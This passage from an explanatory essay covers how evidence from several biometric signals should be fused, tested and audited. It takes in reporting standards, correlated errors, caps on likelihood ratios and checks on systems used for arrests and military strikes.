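This report is too long for an officer who has 20 seconds to decide. The screen could instead show "Possible lead from one clip, not an identification", with the full report a click away. There is also no good evidence that jurors would understand the longer version better. In one study that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, a chart for converting prior probabilities to posterior ones didn't reduce the prosecutor's fallacy, which 9% of participants committed with the chart and 8% without it. The details would be most useful to a defence expert or an auditor, who could use them to find a mistake that the original display hides.

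### What existing rules require

ISO 21043, an international standard for forensic science, has separate parts on interpreting and reporting evidence. According to Morrison and colleagues, the 2025 part on interpretation supports expressing likelihood ratios in words, either with numbers or instead of them. The part on reporting recommends showing the whole verbal scale, and the experiment on "weak or limited support" suggests this is worth doing. The standard is written for forensic work, so an agency that uses an app to find people to arrest may never apply it.

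Intelligence Community Directive 203, the guidance for US intelligence agencies, distinguishes the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence in the estimate of that likelihood. Confidence depends on the quality of the sources and reasoning. Likelihood phrases have fixed ranges, so "very likely" means 80–95% and "almost no chance" means 1–5%. Analysts are not supposed to state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two.

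The fixed ranges are meant to keep people from reading different odds into the same phrase. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the office that produced it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

Under the directive, an analyst with the four signals and prior odds of 1 to 10,000 could write that there is almost no chance the candidate is X. The analyst could add, in a separate sentence, that confidence in this judgement is moderate because all the evidence comes from one clip. ELITE's "confidence score" blurs the distinction between likelihood and confidence. The age and source of a record affect how much confidence an address deserves, but an officer who sees 98.95 out of 100 will probably read it as a likelihood.

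The EU's AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military purposes.

A second reviewer adds less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 1% of false matches, but the figure could be close to 10% if they compare the same blurred face with the same lookalike's photograph. The Act requires them to verify the match separately, but not to use different evidence.

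## How to test a combined system

The clearer report on the four signals relied on invented test counts. To get real ones, a tester has to run the whole system on people of known identity, because separate tests of each signal can't show how often the signals go wrong together. Such a test has five steps:

1. Record every signal from the same people, in conditions like those where the system will be used.
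2. Include relatives and lookalikes among the impostors, and report their results separately.
3. Count how often each combination of signals falsely matches the same stranger.
4. Compare those counts with what independence predicts.
5. Fit the fusion on some of the people, then score its output on others.

### Recording the right people

The first step rules out chimeric users, which combine signals from different people and so break the links that cause shared errors. It also requires testers to choose a setting. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) distinguishes tests on stored samples, tests with volunteers in a realistic mock-up, and tests of a system in actual use. Tests in actual use have the right conditions, but testers struggle to establish who each person was. For a camera that watches a distant road, the practical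 compromise is to film volunteers on a similar road at the same range.

A test result may not hold under other conditions. Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield, in *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing*, argue that a test measures everything present in it, including the subjects' behaviour and the season. A tester who records the distance, light and camera angle for each clip can at least find out whether the signals fail together more often in some conditions than in others.

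Labelling mistakes are a particular danger when testers count shared errors, because if a volunteer's footage is filed under the wrong name, every signal will seem to make a false match at once. Mansfield and Wayman warn that mistakes in data collection can easily outnumber the device's own errors. Testers should therefore investigate every joint false match, using criteria set in advance so that they don't explain away real errors.

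A test needs to report results for relatives separately, because a few relatives make little difference to an average over a million strangers. It also needs many pairs of relatives. In the earlier example, a wanted man's brother had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all three comparisons, so a test with 100 pairs of brothers would probably produce no false matches.

### Counting shared errors

Suppose face, gait and body shape programs each have a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and a tester makes a million impostor comparisons with all three. The table compares the number of false matches expected if the signals are independent with the number expected if their scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5.

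| False matches on | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Face and gait | 1 | 54 |
| Face, gait and body shape | 0.001 | 9 |

A million comparisons are far too few to confirm the product rule's figure of 1 in a billion for a match on all three signals, but they can easily refute it. If the signals were independent, only about 1 in 1,000 such tests would produce even one triple match. Nine triple matches in a single test would mean that a triple match has a likelihood ratio of about 110,000 at most, rather than up to a billion.

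Matches on two signals are often more useful for testing than matches on three because they are more common. A test of 100,000 comparisons would probably contain about five strangers who match on both face and gait, whereas the expected number would be 0.1 if the two signals were independent. The tester should also count how often the signals miss the right person at the same time, since shared misses make low scores look like stronger evidence against a match than they are.

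### What a test without errors can show

A test may also find no joint false matches at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in N independent comparisons is (1 − p) to the power N. This chance falls to 5% when N × p is about 3, which gives the *rule of three*:

highest plausible rate (95% confidence) = 3 ÷ N

If a tester runs 3,000 independent comparisons and finds no false match, the false match rate is probably no higher than 1 in 1,000. To check a rate of 1 in a billion directly, the tester would need about 3 billion comparisons that use all the signals together, with no false match.

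Strictly independent comparisons can't use the same person twice, so 3 billion of them would require 6 billion volunteers. Comparing everyone with everyone else would produce as many pairs from about 77,500 people, but one man with a common face and an ordinary walk might then account for many of the false matches. Mansfield and Wayman still recommend these extra comparisons because they reduce the uncertainty. But they advise testers to recruit as many people as practical first, since ten pairs of samples from each of 100 people provide less certainty than one pair from each of 1,000.

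The rule also helps with claims of perfect accuracy. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* reports that a fingerprint product had a false acceptance rate of "0 percent", against a benchmark of 1%. No test can show that the true rate is zero. Three hundred independent comparisons without an error would support the 1% benchmark, but not a claim of 1 in a million.

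Mansfield and Wayman give a *rule of 30* for tests in which errors occur. After 30 errors, a tester can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. At nine triple matches per million comparisons, observing 30 would take more than 3 million comparisons.

### Capping the likelihood ratio

Software can report ratios far beyond anything its test supports, because a fitted curve continues past the last score in the data. Morrison and Poh, in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*, describe a case in which the question was which of two sisters was speaking on a mobile phone recording. Each sister supplied five recordings for comparison. Four methods all favoured the younger sister, but by very different amounts:

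| Method | Ratio in favour of the younger sister | Largest ratio for a recording of known origin |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted bell curves | about 2 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Bayesian method | 2,439 | 4,876 |
| Regularised logistic regression | 4.6 | 26.6 |
| Fitted bell curves with a cap | 5 | 5 |

Ten recordings can't justify a ratio of 10⁴⁰. The Bayesian method allows for uncertainty about the curves, as Brümmer and Swart's method did. Regularised logistic regression adds imaginary cases to the data. At every score, half of these are labelled as one sister and half as the other, which pulls the ratios towards 1. Morrison and Poh gave the imaginary cases the weight of five real ones and admit that this number is arbitrary.

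The cap replaces any higher ratio with a fixed limit. To find the limit, a tester takes each ratio t above 1 in the test results, adds one imaginary error of each kind, and checks whether

t × (impostor pairs above t + 1) ÷ (all impostor pairs + 1) + (genuine pairs at or below t + 1) ÷ (all genuine pairs + 1) < 1

The left side is the weighted error from accepting only pairs with ratios above t, when a false match counts t times as much as a miss. The right side is the weighted error from ignoring the evidence and accepting nobody. The cap is the highest t at which using the evidence is still better. For the sisters, whose recordings were completely distinct, the condition becomes t/6 + 1/6 < 1, so the cap is 5. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *lir.algorithms.bayeserror* module calculates caps of this kind.

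With 3,000 impostor comparisons, no false matches and hardly any misses, the cap is close to 3,000. The rule of three would support a ratio of only about 1,000, so the cap is less cautious. The cap also treats comparisons as independent even when they reuse the same people.

Fitting the weights jointly and then applying a cap would preserve more of the evidence than capping the product rule's ratios. In the earlier four-signal example, the candidate's correct ratio is 121. The product rule gives him 160,000, and a cap would cut that to about 19, because strangers reach the higher values much too often.

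Caution can reduce accuracy even when the ratios are calibrated. Morrison and Poh fused two voice programs and got a Cllr of 0.241 with ordinary logistic regression but 0.286 with the regularised version (lower is better). The better program alone had scored 0.261 without regularisation, so regularisation lost more accuracy than the second program had added.

### Fusion when nobody knows the dependence

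If nobody has measured how the signals depend on one another, a designer can use a fusion rule that doesn't require that measurement. The simplest rule uses only the strongest signal. The designer has to choose that signal before seeing the results, because picking whichever has the highest ratio gives every stranger several chances to score high.

Averaging the likelihood ratios uses all the signals. A correct likelihood ratio averages at most 1 among strangers, because the many low ratios offset the few high ones. The average of several signals' ratios has the same property however the signals depend on one another, so at most 1 stranger in 1,000 can have an average of 1,000 or more. This reasoning comes from research on *e-values*, a family of evidence measures that includes likelihood ratios. *E-values* (2019) states that multiplying e-values is valid if they are independent. *Merging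 sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) explains that when their dependence is unknown, averaging is essentially the best rule that treats them all alike.

Robotics engineers face the same problem when they combine two estimates of a position, such as a man's location according to two tracking systems. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that treating such estimates as independent produces overconfident results, and recommends *covariance intersection* instead. For a single measurement, with V₁ and V₂ as the variances of the two estimates, it calculates the combined variance V from

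1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. If the estimates were independent, both terms would have a weight of 1. Two independent estimates with a variance of 1 would therefore combine to a variance of ½, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) calls this kind of gap "the price of not knowing the correlation".

Covariance intersection is more useful when the estimates have different strengths. Suppose one camera locates a man with a variance of 1 from side to side and 100 in depth, and for another camera these variances are reversed. With equal weights, the method gives a variance of about 2 in both directions, compared with about 1 if the errors were independent. *State Estimation* (2026) criticizes the method as pessimistic because it cannot use any independent information in the sources.

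Applying the same weighting to the logarithms of the likelihood ratios gives their geometric mean. This is never higher than the ordinary average, so it has the same guarantee about strangers. Combining two copies of a ratio of 100 this way still gives 100.

The *cautious rule*, which Shao and colleagues list among the standard methods for overlapping evidence, works with belief functions. In a belief function, part of the belief can be left uncommitted. Suppose the face result assigns a belief of 0.8 to X and leaves 0.2 uncommitted, while the gait result assigns 0.6 and leaves 0.4. The rule for independent sources multiplies the uncommitted parts, which leaves 0.08 and raises the belief in X to 0.92. The cautious rule keeps the smaller uncommitted part, so the belief stays at 0.8. For likelihood ratios, the cautious rule amounts to multiplying the strongest ratio in favour by the strongest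 ratio against and ignoring the rest.

| Rule | Four ratios of 20 | Ratios of 100, 10 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 160,000 | 100 |
| Strongest signal only | 20 | 100 |
| Ordinary average | 20 | 37 |
| Geometric mean | 20 | 4.6 |
| Cautious rule | 20 | 10 |

With four ratios of 20, all four alternatives to the product rule give 20. These rules understate the evidence sixfold if the signals' correlation is 0.5, where the result should be 121, and 8,000-fold if the signals are independent. The second column shows that the rules differ greatly in how much contrary evidence changes their results. The signal that counts against a match barely changes the ordinary average, and it has no effect when only the strongest signal is used.

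None of these rules is safe for every candidate. In the earlier example of a strong face score and a weak gait score that shared most of their noise, one candidate's correct ratio was 3.7, but the strongest signal alone gives 20, the average 11 and the geometric mean 7. The guarantee about averages limits how often strangers get high values but doesn't make each value correct.

A designer who knows that some of the evidence is independent can preserve more of its combined strength. Shao and colleagues mention a version of covariance intersection that separates independent errors from those of unknown correlation. In the road example, the face had a ratio of 100, the gait 10 and the phone 100. If the phone record is independent of the video, the designer can use only the face from the video and multiply its ratio by the phone's. This gives 10,000, compared with 100,000 from multiplying all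 three ratios.

### Why agreement cannot certify accuracy

Because tests with known answers are expensive, evaluators may instead judge a system by how often its signals agree. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates observers' error rates without known answers. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority's, and estimates how often each observer differs from them. It then gives the more reliable observers more weight, revises the answers, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing much.

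The usual version assumes that the observers' errors are conditionally independent. Suppose three programs are wrong on the same 10% of cases and all give the same wrong answer each time. They always agree, so the method gives them an estimated error rate of zero.

Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this matters using pairs of language models that judged whether claims were true. They used the Dawid–Skene method to estimate a ceiling on how often both models would accept the same false claim. On claims about film reviews, the actual rate exceeded the ceiling for about two thirds of the pairs. But with one type of classifier, the rate stayed within the ceiling for every pair on two of the other datasets.

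They also found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without knowing the answers. They give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. But if both models accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent, and no analysis of the answers alone can distinguish them from correct ones.

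The proportion of shared errors this check detects depends on how the models' answers are obtained. It caught 71–98% of them in the models' direct answers, partly because the models tended to answer yes to everything. After a correction for that tendency, it caught 30–78%. When classifiers read the answers from the models' internal activity, it caught only 5–39% on three of the four datasets.

The researchers also trained a detector to flag suspicious agreements. On simple factual statements, reviewing the most suspicious tenth of the claims that both models accepted uncovered 78% of the errors they shared. A detector trained on other kinds of claims uncovered only 38%.

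Identification systems can contradict themselves in similar ways. If the face and gait programs each match one clip to both X and Y, who are different people, both programs have made an error. If they place X in two distant cities at the same minute, at least one of those identifications is wrong. An auditor can count such contradictions without knowing who anyone is, but the count would miss a stranger who consistently matches X on every signal.

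### Checks while the system is in use

An operator can recalculate a fused score with one signal removed at a time. If the score drops sharply without the face signal, the case depends on the face, even if the screen shows four signals agreeing. But a score that changes little may still depend on one source. In the four-signal example, removing any one signal lowers the ratio only from 121 to 90. If all four signals come from one clip in which the tracker swapped two men, the ratio of 121 is worthless. The operator should therefore also recalculate the score with all signals from the same clip, phone or report removed together.

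Human review works better as blind verification, in which the reviewer doesn't see the score or the other signals. Supervisors need to send non-matches as well as matches, because a reviewer who receives only matches can guess the first result. Reviewers can also write down what they see in the blurred image before they look at the clear photograph. This would make it harder to repeat the mistake of the FBI examiners, who read details of Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint into the blurred one from Madrid.

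Supervisors can measure reviewers' accuracy by mixing cases with known answers, such as volunteers and their lookalikes, in with real ones. If reviewers wrongly confirm about 10% of false matches, 300 hidden lookalikes would produce about 30 errors. By the rule of 30, that is enough to place the true rate between about 7% and 13%. The test cases have to be as difficult as real ones, and reviewers must not be able to recognise them as tests.

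A system that passed its first test may become less accurate as conditions change. Operators of large biometric systems also test them in use to check performance and reset thresholds, according to the National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010). To check calibration, they need to find out what happened in a random sample of cases, including matches that nobody acted on. Police who follow up only their arrests will learn little about the cases in which an officer doubted the match. Hannig and Iyer's method compares stated likelihood ratios with known outcomes and gives a confidence interval for the discrepancy, so a small audit won't look more conclusive than it is.

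### When nobody learns the answer

Investigators may never establish who died in a military strike. Suppose they identify the dead in 40 of 100 strikes and find that 4 of those strikes hit the wrong person. If nothing is known about the other 60, the share of all strikes that hit the wrong person could be anything from 4% to 64%. If the 40 were a random sample, the plausible range would narrow to about 3–24%. But investigators probably learn more about strikes in places they can reach, which are not a random sample. Counting every unidentified person as a militant would give an error rate of 4%, but that assumes all 60 unresolved strikes hit the right person.

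An auditor can check the reasoning behind a strike without knowing whether the target was a militant. The file might count several pieces of evidence from one phone as independent, or cite an earlier suspicion as if it confirmed a later one. The auditor can correct these errors and recalculate the strength of the evidence.

The agency can also run its system on people whose work is well documented, such as aid workers and journalists. If the system flags none of 3,000 unrelated people of this kind, its false alarm rate for people like them is probably below 1 in 1,000. This would test the most likely mistakes more directly than SKYNET's comparison with random phones did. However, the agency would need a list of their phones, and they might have good reason not to give one to an armed force.

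Contradictions can reveal some errors after the fact. If an agency reports killing the same man twice, at least one report is wrong. Analysts can also write down beforehand what they expect to find, such as the number of people in a car or explosives in its boot, and compare it with the evidence afterwards. In Kabul, journalists could investigate the claim that Zemari Ahmadi's containers held explosives, but his supposed membership of Islamic State was harder to disprove.

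None of these checks measures how often the people selected for attack were militants. To measure that, someone has to investigate a random sample of strikes and have enough access to establish who died.
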